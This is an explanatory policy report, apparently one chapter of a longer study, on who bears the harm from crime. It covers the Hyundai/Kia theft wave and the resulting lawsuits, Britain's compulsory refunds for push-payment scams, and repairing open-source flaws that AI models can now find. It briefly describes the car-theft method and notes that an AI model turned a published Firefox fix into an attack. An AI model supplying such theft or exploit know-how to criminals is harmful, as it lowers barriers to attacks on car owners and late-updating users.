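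For years the omission had little visible effect. Before 2020, Hyundai and Kia owners made theft claims at about the national average rate, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2024) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims. The cars were easy to steal, but few thieves knew how. Insurers who set premiums from past claims had no reason to charge these owners more, so the price of insurance did not reflect the weakness.

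The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarised the allegations of cities suing Kia and Hyundai in its *Order Certifying Question to the New York Court of Appeals* (2025). According to the cities, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who called themselves the Kia Boyz began posting videos in late 2020 showing how to steal the companies' cars. A thief broke a window, removed the cover under the steering column and turned the ignition with a USB connector, often in less than a minute. The car owners' complaint, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Regarding Motion to Dismiss* (2023), alleged that thieves could also recognise vulnerable cars by looking through the window for a traditional ignition.

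The videos taught would-be thieves the skill they lacked, for free and without AI. In the second half of 2023, Hyundai and Kia owners made theft claims more than 11 times as often as in the first half of 2020, and more than eight times as often as owners of other brands. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of the two brands rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

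Many of the people harmed had never owned one of these cars. In Minneapolis alone, the thefts were linked to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 vehicle accidents in 2022. Young people were stealing the cars for status, and some filmed themselves speeding through school zones. Hidden trackers might have deterred these young people less than they deter professional thieves, since each young person may have stolen only a few cars.

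Some of these thefts probably replaced thefts of other brands, and the Attorney General's figures for Saint Paul allow a rough estimate of how many. Of every 100 cars stolen there in 2021, five were Hyundais or Kias. In 2022, thefts of the two brands rose by 611%, to about 36 on that scale, and made up 30.5% of all car thefts. The total was therefore about 117, so thefts of other brands fell from 95 to about 81. If the whole fall came from thieves switching to easier cars, 14 of the 31 additional Hyundai and Kia thefts replaced thefts of other brands and 17 were new. This is one city over one year, and thefts of other brands may have fallen for other reasons, but the estimate suggests that the unprotected cars both drew thieves away from other brands and led to additional thefts.

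### Wheel locks and a software fix

The carmakers suggested that owners use steering-wheel locks, and gave some cities free locks to distribute, but did not recall the cars to install immobilisers. The cities alleged that the locks were "not entirely effective". Owners also have to use the lock on every trip, and city staff have to hand out the free ones. A thief can see the lock from the pavement, which may save the owner a broken window, but the thief may then target another Kia in the street.

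In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update that lets the car start only when the key is in the ignition. It works only if the driver locks the doors with the remote fob, but IIHS noted that many people use the switch on the door instead. Some cars could not take the update because they had no alarm system. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, about 20% of the affected vehicles were ineligible.

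By May 2025 the Highway Loss Data Institute had estimated the effect of Hyundai and Kia's anti-theft software three times. The first estimate used claims from 2023, and the second put the reduction in theft claims at 48%. The third, *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025), extended the data to the end of 2024.

| Claims on updated cars, compared with eligible cars without the update | First estimate | Third estimate |
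|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Thefts of the whole car | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims | 61% higher | 50% higher |

The institute adjusted for the model, the state, the driver's age and several other differences, but it could not measure how careful each owner was. Owners who had the update installed may also be more likely to park in a garage, in which case the estimates overstate the software's effect.

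Displacement could also distort comparisons between cars with and without the update. In December 2023, updated Hyundais had 14 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, while those without the update had 28. The software may have halved thefts of the updated cars and left the others unaffected. But the figures would be the same if it had prevented no thefts overall and thieves had moved from the updated cars to the rest. About 30% of eligible Hyundais had the update, so in that case both groups would have had about 24 claims per 1,000 without it.

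Theft claims also fell among cars without the update during 2024, which counts against displacement on that scale. This narrowed the gap between the two groups and explains some of the drop from the first estimate to the third. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggested that the update and greater awareness of it may have deterred thieves from trying to steal cars in either group. That would be a diffusion of benefits, like the one from LoJack.

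The update's direct protection was too small to explain the whole decline. Hyundai reported in July 2024 that it had updated 61% of eligible cars. If the software reduced thefts of those cars by 46%, it prevented about 28% of thefts of eligible Hyundais. Theft claims on eligible Hyundais fell by 71% between their peak in mid-2023 and December 2024. Deterrence may explain some of the rest, but the fashion for stealing these cars may also have passed, as IIHS had expected. The data cannot show how much each contributed.

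### Why vandalism rose

The increase in vandalism claims is a sign of displacement from theft to vandalism. A thief who breaks into an updated car and fails to start it leaves a smashed window or a damaged steering column, so the owner claims for vandalism rather than theft. IIHS added that some frustrated thieves may take items from inside the car instead.

Suppose that every 1,000 cars without the update have 20 theft claims and 10 vandalism claims a year. On the first estimate, 1,000 updated cars would have 9.4 theft claims and 16.1 vandalism claims, which is 10.6 fewer thefts and 6.1 more cases of vandalism. The update would still be worthwhile, because a broken window costs much less than a stolen car and does not put a reckless driver on the road.

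Thieves still damage updated cars because they cannot see the software. Hidden protection may deter them from the whole group of cars, but the owner of an updated car still pays for the damage done by thieves who are not deterred. The carmakers therefore supplied a window sticker with the update. If thieves believe the sticker, it should prevent some of these break-ins, but it also makes it easier for them to switch to cars without one.

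### What the carmakers agreed to pay

The software update did not work for some owners. At the news conference announcing the states' settlement in December 2025, one man said thieves had stolen his car nine times, seven of them after the update, according to Carrier Management (2025). The states alleged that thieves often bypassed it.

Minnesota led a coalition of 35 attorneys general in that settlement. Hyundai and Kia agreed to offer owners a zinc-reinforced part that keeps thieves from reaching the ignition, even if their cars already had the software update. They had previously offered this part only for cars that could not take the update. The carmakers estimated that fitting it to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million. They also agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States, which changed little because immobilisers had been standard on all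 their models since 2023.

The eligible models are the same as those in the owners' lawsuit, which covered more than nine million vehicles. If all of them still need the part, $500 million is about $55 per car. That is a modest price for the missing protection, but the companies agreed to pay it only after five years of thefts.

Under the settlement, the carmakers pay for the hardware, but owners have to book an appointment and take the car to a dealer within a year of receiving notice. Anyone who misses the letter or cannot spare the time may remain exposed. The carmakers also pay up to $4.5 million in restitution for thefts and attempted thefts, or about 50 cents per car. Owners can claim restitution only if they had received or booked the software update before thieves stole or tried to steal their car, and only if this happened on or after April 29, 2025. A further $4.5 million covers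 the states' investigation costs.

Owners had separately won a class action settlement worth $200 million, with up to $145 million going to drivers (Carrier Management, 2023). Two people objected that the settlement shortchanged owners whose cars had never been stolen or that the total was too low. An appeals court rejected their arguments in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*).

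Insurers are trying to recover much more. An insurer that compensates a policyholder can often take over that person's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. Several hundred insurers sought more than $1 billion from the carmakers, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Hyundai and Kia argued that this was unfair because insurers had collected premiums for accepting the risk of theft. Judge James Selna, who oversees the combined lawsuits in California, refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

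In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived claims by about 200 insurers against the carmakers' Korean parent companies, Santiago reported. The court ruled on whether American courts had jurisdiction over the parents, and sent part of that question back to the trial court. It did not decide whether the carmakers were responsible for the thefts. If the insurers eventually win, the carmakers will bear losses that premiums would otherwise spread among everyone with car insurance.

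### Whether a carmaker owes cities protection from thieves

Cities paid for police, emergency services and repairs to public property because of the thefts, though they had neither bought nor insured the cars. Seventeen local governments in seven states sued Hyundai and Kia to recover such costs. One of their claims was negligence, for which a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. American law usually imposes no duty to control what a criminal does to someone else. It makes exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, but the cities did not claim to have one.

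They argued instead that the carmakers themselves were careless. On this view, a manufacturer's duty to design and sell its cars with reasonable care arises before any thief is involved. Selna accepted the argument in November 2023 and let most of the case continue. He reasoned that people leave cars in public places, thieves foreseeably steal the unprotected ones, and victims then call the police. A manufacturer's decision about theft protection therefore affects how much work others must do.

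The carmakers warned that such a duty would create unlimited liability, because any government could bill the maker of any defective product for public services. Selna replied that the case concerned particular circumstances, in which manufacturers had left out anti-theft technology and cities had paid for the resulting thefts. The cities also described the burden of fitting the technology as "relatively slight". This is close to the least-cost avoider argument, since a carmaker can add one part at the factory while a city must respond to thousands of thefts.

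On June 20, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld Selna's decision under Wisconsin and Ohio law in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). Wisconsin was the easier case because its courts say that everyone owes "a duty to the world at large" to protect others from foreseeable harm. For Ohio, the judges relied on a 2002 decision that let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers for negligence in how they made and distributed their weapons. The judges treated the cities' allegations as true, as courts must at that stage. They did not find that Hyundai and Kia had been negligent, and the ruling is not binding precedent for other cases.

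Judge Bridget Bade dissented because she thought federal law blocked the claims. She argued that the federal standard deliberately let manufacturers choose among anti-theft devices, and that a state duty to fit immobilisers would remove that choice. Selna had rejected this argument, reasoning that the cities asked only for reasonable protection, such as an immobiliser. Bade was unconvinced because she found only four vague references to "equivalent" technology in the 543-paragraph complaint. The other two judges declined to consider the issue.

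The Ninth Circuit let the local governments' lawsuits against Kia and Hyundai continue, but it did not decide whether federal law blocks them. This is easy to miss in the local governments' own account. Writing for the National Association of Counties in *NACo Legal Advocacy*, Mellerio and Jackson presented the case as a dispute over federal preemption and called the ruling a significant victory.

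### The question New York did not answer

New York had no clear precedent, so on the same day the Ninth Circuit asked the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, whether the carmakers owed New York cities a duty of reasonable care. The closest decision was *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers over how they marketed and distributed their weapons. The Court of Appeals found no duty, worried about the very large number of possible plaintiffs and the long chain of sellers, buyers and thieves between a manufacturer and a shooting.

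The Ninth Circuit distinguished the cities' case from *Hamilton*, in which the relatives had not claimed that the guns were defective. The New York court had remarked that "if anything, the problem is that they work too well". The cities claimed that the cars were defective because they lacked adequate protection from theft. *Hamilton* had also gone to trial, where the relatives failed to show that different marketing would have prevented their injuries. The cities' case had not reached trial, so the judges had to assume that an immobiliser or equivalent device would have prevented or reduced the harm.

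The New York Court of Appeals agreed to take the question in September 2025 (*City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc*, 2025). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to reject any duty based only on the foreseeability of a crime. The case settled on April 3, 2026, before the court had answered (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

In September 2026 Kansas City authorised a settlement with the carmakers as part of a national agreement. The city did not disclose the amount and planned to put the money into its Violence Prevention Fund, according to a KSHB report quoted in *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). Settlements like this can compensate a city, but they do not produce a ruling on what other manufacturers would owe in similar cases.

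### Why Ohio's cities lost on a different point

Selna dismissed the negligence claims of five Ohio cities eight days before the Ninth Circuit ruled that Ohio law could impose a duty on the carmakers. Patti (2025), in *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*, reported the decision on June 12. The two rulings concerned different questions. The Ninth Circuit considered only whether Ohio's judge-made law recognised a duty, while Selna considered whether an Ohio statute had abolished this type of claim, regardless of any duty the carmakers might owe.

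The Ohio Product Liability Act abolishes judge-made claims that a product's design or sale unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the general public. The cities argued that they were suing over their own expenses, but Selna found that the Act covered their complaint because it also repeatedly alleged danger to the public (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Tentative Order Regarding Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*). A summary of the final ruling in Midpage's *In Re* (2025) gives the same reason.

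Selna let the cities try again by alleging harm only to themselves. He doubted this would be easy, and asked in a footnote whether harm to a public body wasn't also harm to the public. Ohio's cities could therefore win the argument about duty and still recover nothing, because the legislature had barred the type of claim they had brought.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

AI models can remove a barrier to misuse, as the Kia Boyz videos did. The cars' flaw had existed for years, but the harm began when instructions became free and easy to follow. Once the method had spread, nobody could take it back, so someone had to repair the cars. Much of the harm fell on people who had no contract with the carmaker. Selna's reasoning that a manufacturer's choices determine the burden on others could apply to an AI developer that releases a model with weak safeguards.

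But Hyundai and Kia made the cars that were stolen, while an AI developer makes a tool that can be used to commit a crime. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the company that sold the hospital insecure software is in a position closer to Kia's. The AI developer is closer to the gun manufacturers in *Hamilton*, because a model that finds a real flaw is working properly. A plaintiff could still argue that the model was defective because it lacked safeguards, and courts would have to settle that along with other disputes over developers' liability.

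Plaintiffs would also find it harder to show what an AI developer should have done and whether it would have helped. Other carmakers fitted immobilisers to almost all their models, and Hyundai and Kia fitted them to the same models in Canada, so the cities could point to a cheap and proven alternative. AI developers' safeguards differ widely in strength, and a criminal refused by one model may get the same help from another. Liability could also extend much further, because a carmaker's exposure is limited to thefts of its own cars, whereas people can use one AI model against the products of thousands of other companies.

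Hyundai and Kia could still repair cars they had sold a decade earlier. The developer of a closed model can also change its safeguards after release, and its users, unlike car owners, do not have to visit a dealer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a court could make the developer pay for the damage but could not order an effective recall. Software companies, hospitals and other targets would still have to repair their own systems, even if the developer paid for the work.

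## Bank transfer scams: the British rule that makes banks refund victims

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own bank account. The victim may think they are buying a car, joining an investment fund, or moving their savings to a "safe account" on their bank's advice. Because the real customer gives the instruction, checks on passwords and devices do not detect the scam. Before the refund rule, British banks had to refund payments that customers had not authorised, but they could leave APP victims with the loss.

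Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most of these victims. A refund by itself only moves the loss from the victim to firms that had a chance to stop the payment. The rule reduces harm if the cost of refunds leads banks to stop more scams, and if criminals do not make up the lost money elsewhere.

### What AI changes in these scams

A scammer has to reach people, win their trust and find a bank account to receive the money. AI makes the first two easier, because a language model can write convincing messages and converse with many people at once, and voice cloning software can imitate a relative or a company director from a recording. The scammer still needs the account, which usually belongs to a money mule, so banks can still stop the crime at the transfer.

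UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, said that AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. The evidence for this is indirect. The statistics in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) cover scam types, payment methods and where scams began, but not whether the criminal used AI. In a foreword, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection technology, reported 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions, but did not estimate how much of the increase AI caused.

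Losses by type of scam offer a rough test.

| Type of scam | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or the police | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Impersonating a chief executive | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | £85.9m | £118.1m |
| Investment | £107.8m | £221.5m |
| Romance | £36.5m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee (paying to release a larger sum) | £31.3m | £58.4m |

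Losses fell in scams that impersonate a bank, the police or a chief executive, where voice cloning should be most useful. Losses rose in scams that rely on adverts, messages and long conversations. AI-written text could help scammers with those, but losses from purchase scams have grown every year since 2020, starting before such tools were widely available.

Better defences may have hidden the effect of voice cloning. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), one bank introduced new detection rules and an in-app notice that tells customers whether a call is really from the bank, and reports of scammers impersonating it fell by more than 70%. The notice works however good the imitation is, because the customer does not have to judge the voice.

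### How the refund rule works

Many large banks had followed a voluntary code on refunds since 2019. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses, while other firms refunded 17%. The Payment Systems Regulator then made refunds compulsory from 7 October 2024 for Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers almost instantly. The Bank of England introduced a similar rule for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments.

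The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. A claim goes through four steps:

1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank within 13 months of the payment.
2. The bank decides whether the claim qualifies. A dispute with a genuine seller over quality or delivery does not.
3. The bank refunds a valid claim within five business days, although it can pause the deadline to get more information. It does not have to pay more than £85,000 and may deduct up to £100.
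4. The firm that received the money pays the victim's bank half of the refund.

A customer who loses £10,000 therefore gets at least £9,900 back, and each firm pays half of that. Someone who loses £100,000 has no right to the last £15,000, but more than 99% of refundable claims are below the cap.

Charging the receiving firm, which holds the account the criminal uses, was the larger change. Before the rule, that firm generally paid nothing when a scam succeeded. It now has a financial reason to look for mules among its customers. Herley's work on stolen passwords suggested that a shortage of mules can limit theft even when criminals have plenty of victims.

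A bank can refuse a refund if the customer did not take enough care. The rule expects customers to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. Banks cannot use this exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

The rule does not cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between two accounts at the same bank. It also usually excludes transfers between a victim's own accounts. If a criminal can steer a victim towards one of these payments, the bank has less reason to intervene.

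### What happened to losses

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the rule. Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 payment firms, surveyed the industry and held 25 interviews with firms, consumer groups and others. It counted each scam in the month when the victim paid, and only if the victim reported it within six months, so that it could compare recent months fairly with older ones. It then fitted this model:

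Monthly losses = a + b₁ × (January to September 2024) + b₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + summer effects + error

Each bracket equals 1 in the months listed in it and 0 in all others. The constant *a* is the average monthly loss from April to December 2023, before firms began to prepare for the rule. The coefficient b₁ measures the change during the preparation period, and b₂ measures the change since the rule took effect. The summer effects allow for a peak in losses each summer.

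Frontier Economics estimated b₂ as a fall of £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. When it used other dates for the preparation period, the estimated fall ranged from £5.5 million to £7.0 million a month. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in the use of bank transfers does not explain the result.

The estimated fall in the number of scams is less certain. Scam payments fell from 39,600 a month to 34,700, and an average scam involves 1.7 payments, which works out to about 34,800 fewer scams a year. But by June 2025 scam payments had risen to 44,600 a month, above the 2023 peak. Low-value purchase scams had increased, and some firms said that criminals were asking victims to split one large payment into several small ones to avoid setting off alarms.

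The Payment Systems Regulator attributed both reductions to the rule. Frontier Economics concluded only that the rule drove the fall in losses "at least partially". The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group like those in the burglary studies.

The best evidence that the rule mattered comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. The firms with the most to lose from the rule improved the most. Some of this may be chance, since a firm with an unusually bad year tends to move back towards the average. But interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive ordered a review of fraud controls because of the expected refunds. The firm then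 introduced new detection models and held back risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

The £73 million estimate is also based on the assumption that losses would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level. UK Finance's figure for all APP losses fell by 5% in 2023, before the rule took effect. If the losses in the evaluation had kept falling at that rate, nearly £30 million of the reduction would have happened anyway. If they had grown by 5% a year, the rule would have prevented about £100 million of losses. Frontier Economics thinks growth is more likely, because people make more online payments and criminals have better AI tools, but it could not measure either effect.

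### Why the banks' figures show a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. This seems to contradict the evaluation.

Differences in scope explain little of the discrepancy between the two sets of figures. UK Finance counts payments that the rule does not cover, such as £69.6 million sent abroad, and £75.6 million of its total came from business and other non-personal accounts. But losses over Faster Payments alone rose by 20%, to £460.9 million.

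Timing explains more, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, which can be long after the payment. Investment scams account for £63 million of the £92 million increase, and their victims may take 18 months on average to report them. Many of the cases in the 2025 figures therefore began before the rule took effect. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date, losses were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, so the evaluation and UK Finance both show a rise in claimed losses.

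Late reports of investment scams cannot fully explain the gap, because UK Finance's figures for Faster Payments still rose by 21% between those two half-years when Frontier Economics left investment scams out. The difference in the periods compared may explain part of the remaining gap. The evaluation averages the 12 months to September 2025, including the months just after the rule began, while the claims figures cover the end of 2025. Losses may have fallen when the rule took effect and then started to rise again. The evaluation also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, which made up a fifth of losses in 2023.

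Newer figures make the delay a weaker explanation. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. If a bank closed a case in March 2026 after an 18-month delay, the scam would have happened just before the rule took effect, but most purchase scams in those figures must have happened after it.

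Losses are rising, so the first-year reduction may not last. But the rule has not necessarily failed, because losses might have risen faster without it.

### Where the fraud may have gone

Criminals who find British transfers harder to exploit can ask victims to pay another way. In the table, the figures for transfers abroad and cryptocurrency exchanges cover only personal accounts, while most of the others also include businesses.

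| Fraud outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 | Evidence that the rule displaced fraud there |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP scams: transfers abroad | £21m | £60m | Suggestive: losses were stable until 2023, then rose as banks prepared for the rule |
| APP scams: cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m | £153m | Weak: losses were already rising, and have dipped since the rule began |
| APP scams: transfers within one bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | Suggestive but small: the number of payments rose elevenfold |
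| APP scams: Bacs, a slower payment system | £27.9m | £19.1m | None: losses fell |
| Unauthorised fraud | £709m | £703m | None overall: card fraud rose and remote banking fraud fell |

Transfers abroad are the clearest case. Claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900 a year. The timing fits, since scammers whose British mule accounts keep closing have good reason to use foreign ones. But the same controls may also have stopped some transfers abroad, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule. UK Finance also counts a scam when the bank closes the case, so the 2025 figure includes older scams.

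The cryptocurrency figures are harder to interpret. Frontier Economics estimated them using data from 13 firms that handle just over half of Faster Payments. Growth sped up while banks were preparing for the rule, which suggests displacement, but more people were also using cryptocurrency. Many firms had already included these scams in the data behind the £73 million, so subtracting the whole increase would count much of it twice.

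Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought that criminals had moved at least some of their activity elsewhere. Frontier Economics also cites a study by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller of 1.19 million posts on criminal forums, which found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after firms deployed it. The study shows that criminals look for alternatives, but not how much money they make from them.

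Banks' own choices may also have shifted harm. Several firms, particularly smaller ones, moved staff and money away from other kinds of fraud because APP refunds were an immediate cost. Many others said their new monitoring also caught other kinds of fraud, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The fall in remote banking fraud, from £152 million to £104 million, is consistent with their account.

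If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase in transfers abroad, that increase offset just over half of the £73 million reduction. The shift would also hurt victims more than these totals show, because people who send money to a foreign account have no right to the refund they could usually claim if the account were British.

Displacement on that scale would remove most of the rule's measured benefit. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams reported late also fell as much as the others, the net benefit would be £18 million higher. Subtracting £39 million for displacement would then leave anything from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain.

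Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because it thinks fraud would have grown without the rule. Its estimate also leaves out the distress that victims avoided. In a survey, 85% of APP victims reported long-term effects, which a refund may not undo. The argument that the rule reduces harm is therefore reasonable but not secure, and it depends partly on benefits that nobody has estimated in money.

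### Who bears the loss now

The official refund rates range from 65% to 97% because they measure different things. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of all confirmed APP losses after the rule, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88%, but only for claims that firms accepted as refundable. The regulator's announcement of the evaluation gives 97% for claims within the rule's scope, without showing the calculation. The 65% figure is the most useful guide for someone who has lost money and does not know whether their claim will qualify.

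The share of losses refunded also varied by firm, from 21% to 94%, although some of this variation comes from how firms record claims. Former members of the voluntary code still refund about twice the share that other firms do.

Frontier Economics estimates that consumers gain £73 million a year. Of this, £39 million comes from higher refund rates and £34 million is the part of the prevented fraud that victims would once have borne themselves. The total equals the fall in fraud only by coincidence.

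Firms as a group pay about as much in refunds as before, because losses have fallen but firms now refund a larger share of them. The change for individual firms ranged from a saving of £14 million a year to an extra cost of £18 million. For one firm, the increase was 2.6% of its revenue. Most of the other new spending, £31 million to £42 million a year, went on detecting and preventing fraud.

Customers also bear some of the effort, because banks delay and question more payments, mainly those that look risky. Specialist staff sometimes spend hours on the phone with a customer who refuses to believe that an investment or relationship is fake. Banks cannot do this for every small purchase, and one firm described prevention of single low-value scams as "almost non-existent".

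### Whether refunds make people careless

Banks had warned that refunds would create moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss. A buyer who expects a refund might not check whether an online seller is genuine.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that this had happened. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up after it. Consumer groups said they had seen no sign of a change in behaviour.

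These tests could easily miss a real effect. Nobody recorded rejections for carelessness before the rule, and firms say the exception is hard to use. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for carelessness while others rejected none, so the average reflects firms' policies as well as their customers' behaviour. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. The rest could not have become careless because of it, so moral hazard could still grow as awareness spreads.

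Several firms expected customers to become less careful first with low-value purchases. One said that "the incentive for customers to be cautious has been taken away", but conceded it could not prove the consequences. Purchase scam payments have risen by more than 10% since the rule began, which fits that worry but could equally reflect criminals choosing scams that banks find hard to spot. The theory is less plausible for larger scams, because few people would knowingly risk their savings for a refund that might not come.

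Another risk is that customers invent scams to claim refunds, but firms confirmed this in only 0.2% of claims. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among the 18 firms that supplied data, but the whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms that had not joined the voluntary code.

### The banks' case against platforms

UK Finance objects that banks pay for scams that begin elsewhere. In its data, 66% of APP cases in 2025 started online and 17% through calls or texts. Banks are the only sector that has to refund victims, and UK Finance says other sectors "continue to profit from fraudulent activity on their platforms". It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute money, and online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment.

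The 66% overstates the platforms' share of the damage, because many online cases are small purchase scams. Online sources account for 32% of losses and telecoms for 28%. Banks could not identify the origin of another 24%, and the rest of the data relies on what victims remember. Charging the company where each scam began would therefore lead to many disputes over its origin.

Banks are also well placed to prevent the harm. The money in every APP scam has to pass through a bank account, wherever the scammer first contacted the victim, and the receiving firm chose to open that account. The large reductions at the worst-performing firms suggest that some had neglected measures they could have taken earlier. UK Finance says reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", but BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin wrote in the same publication that it is "fundamentally reshaping incentives".

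There is still a case for making platforms pay part of the cost. A bank sees a payment only after the scammer has won the victim's trust, whereas a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone replies. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. Platforms could answer that they already have duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, but those duties do not make them share the cost of refunds.

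The Payment Systems Regulator partly agrees with the banks and has called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms companies. It promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. It also planned to consult on making banks apply the refund rule more consistently.

### How other governments divide the duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses according to who failed in their duties. A bank that neglected a required safeguard, such as sending real-time alerts, refunds the victim in full. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed to block scam texts as required, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which criminals steal login details and make the payment themselves. It excludes scams in which the victim authorises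 the payment, and it does not require platforms to pay.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, applies to banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms once the government designates their sector. Companies in a designated sector must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and face large fines if they do not. Victims get no automatic refund, but can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties.

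The European Union's planned payment rules are closer to what British banks want. Under a provisional agreement of November 2025, a bank would refund customers tricked by a scammer posing as that bank. The bank could then recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rules, which do not yet apply, would give platforms a reason to act on reports and let victims deal only with their bank. But a platform would owe nothing for a new advert that nobody had reported.

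## Repairing shared software when AI can find its flaws

A programmer can repair a software flaw once for everyone who uses the software, whereas a bank has to stop fraudulent payments one at a time. Most modern software contains open-source components, code that anyone may use and modify for free. A hospital's booking system, a shop's website and a home router may all depend on the same component, and the few people who maintain it are often volunteers. AI can now find flaws in this code faster than its maintainers can repair them.

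### One repair protects many users

Suppose a flaw costs $50,000 to find and repair, and the repair saves each of 10,000 companies $100 in expected losses. Together the companies would gain $950,000 after the cost of the repair, but no single company would pay for it, because it would spend $50,000 to save $100. Buyers of LoJack's hidden tracker received less than 10% of its benefit, and a company that paid for this repair would receive only 0.01%.

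The rest is diffusion of benefits, since it goes to companies that only installed an update. A repair still works when everyone has installed it, or when attackers know exactly who has, whereas silent alarms and hidden trackers depend on offenders not knowing who has them.

One example is wolfSSL, an open-source component that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in it that could have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers' repair can protect all those devices if each manufacturer passes it on.

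### Publishing a fix exposes people who update late

Maintainers have to publish a repair to distribute it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's $1,000 attack on Firefox began with a public fix. A published fix protects people who update promptly, but attackers can use it to target those who update late. This moves harm from prompt updaters to late ones, which is a form of target switch.

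Suppose that 10,000 websites run a program with a flaw that only its maintainers know about. Criminals who discover the flaw can break into every site that still has it. A 2% chance of discovery each month amounts to 21.5% over a year, so the expected number of break-ins is 2,150. The table compares this with publishing a fix, on the pessimistic assumption that criminals then break into every site that updates late.

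| Criminals' monthly chance of finding the flaw themselves | Expected break-ins in a year if it stays secret | Break-ins after a fix, if 10% update late | Break-ins after a fix, if 40% update late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,150 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 7,180 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

In the first row, publishing the fix more than halves the expected break-ins if 10% of sites update late, but nearly doubles them if 40% do. Even when the total falls, the late sites are worse off, because their risk rises from 21.5% to 100%. On these assumptions, publishing reduces expected break-ins only if the share of late sites is smaller than the chance that criminals would have found the flaw anyway.

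AI makes it riskier both to keep a flaw secret and to publish a fix. Criminals using AI are more likely to find the flaw themselves, as in the second row, and can turn a published fix into an attack sooner. If that takes them three days instead of a month, a site that needs two weeks to update will no longer do so in time.

The software industry's usual compromise is to keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers work on a fix. If they finish sooner, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. That second wait protects users less when an AI model can work out the details from the fix.

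### What Project Glasswing found and paid for

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders, in April 2026. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Smaller organisations mostly had to wait for these partners' repairs.

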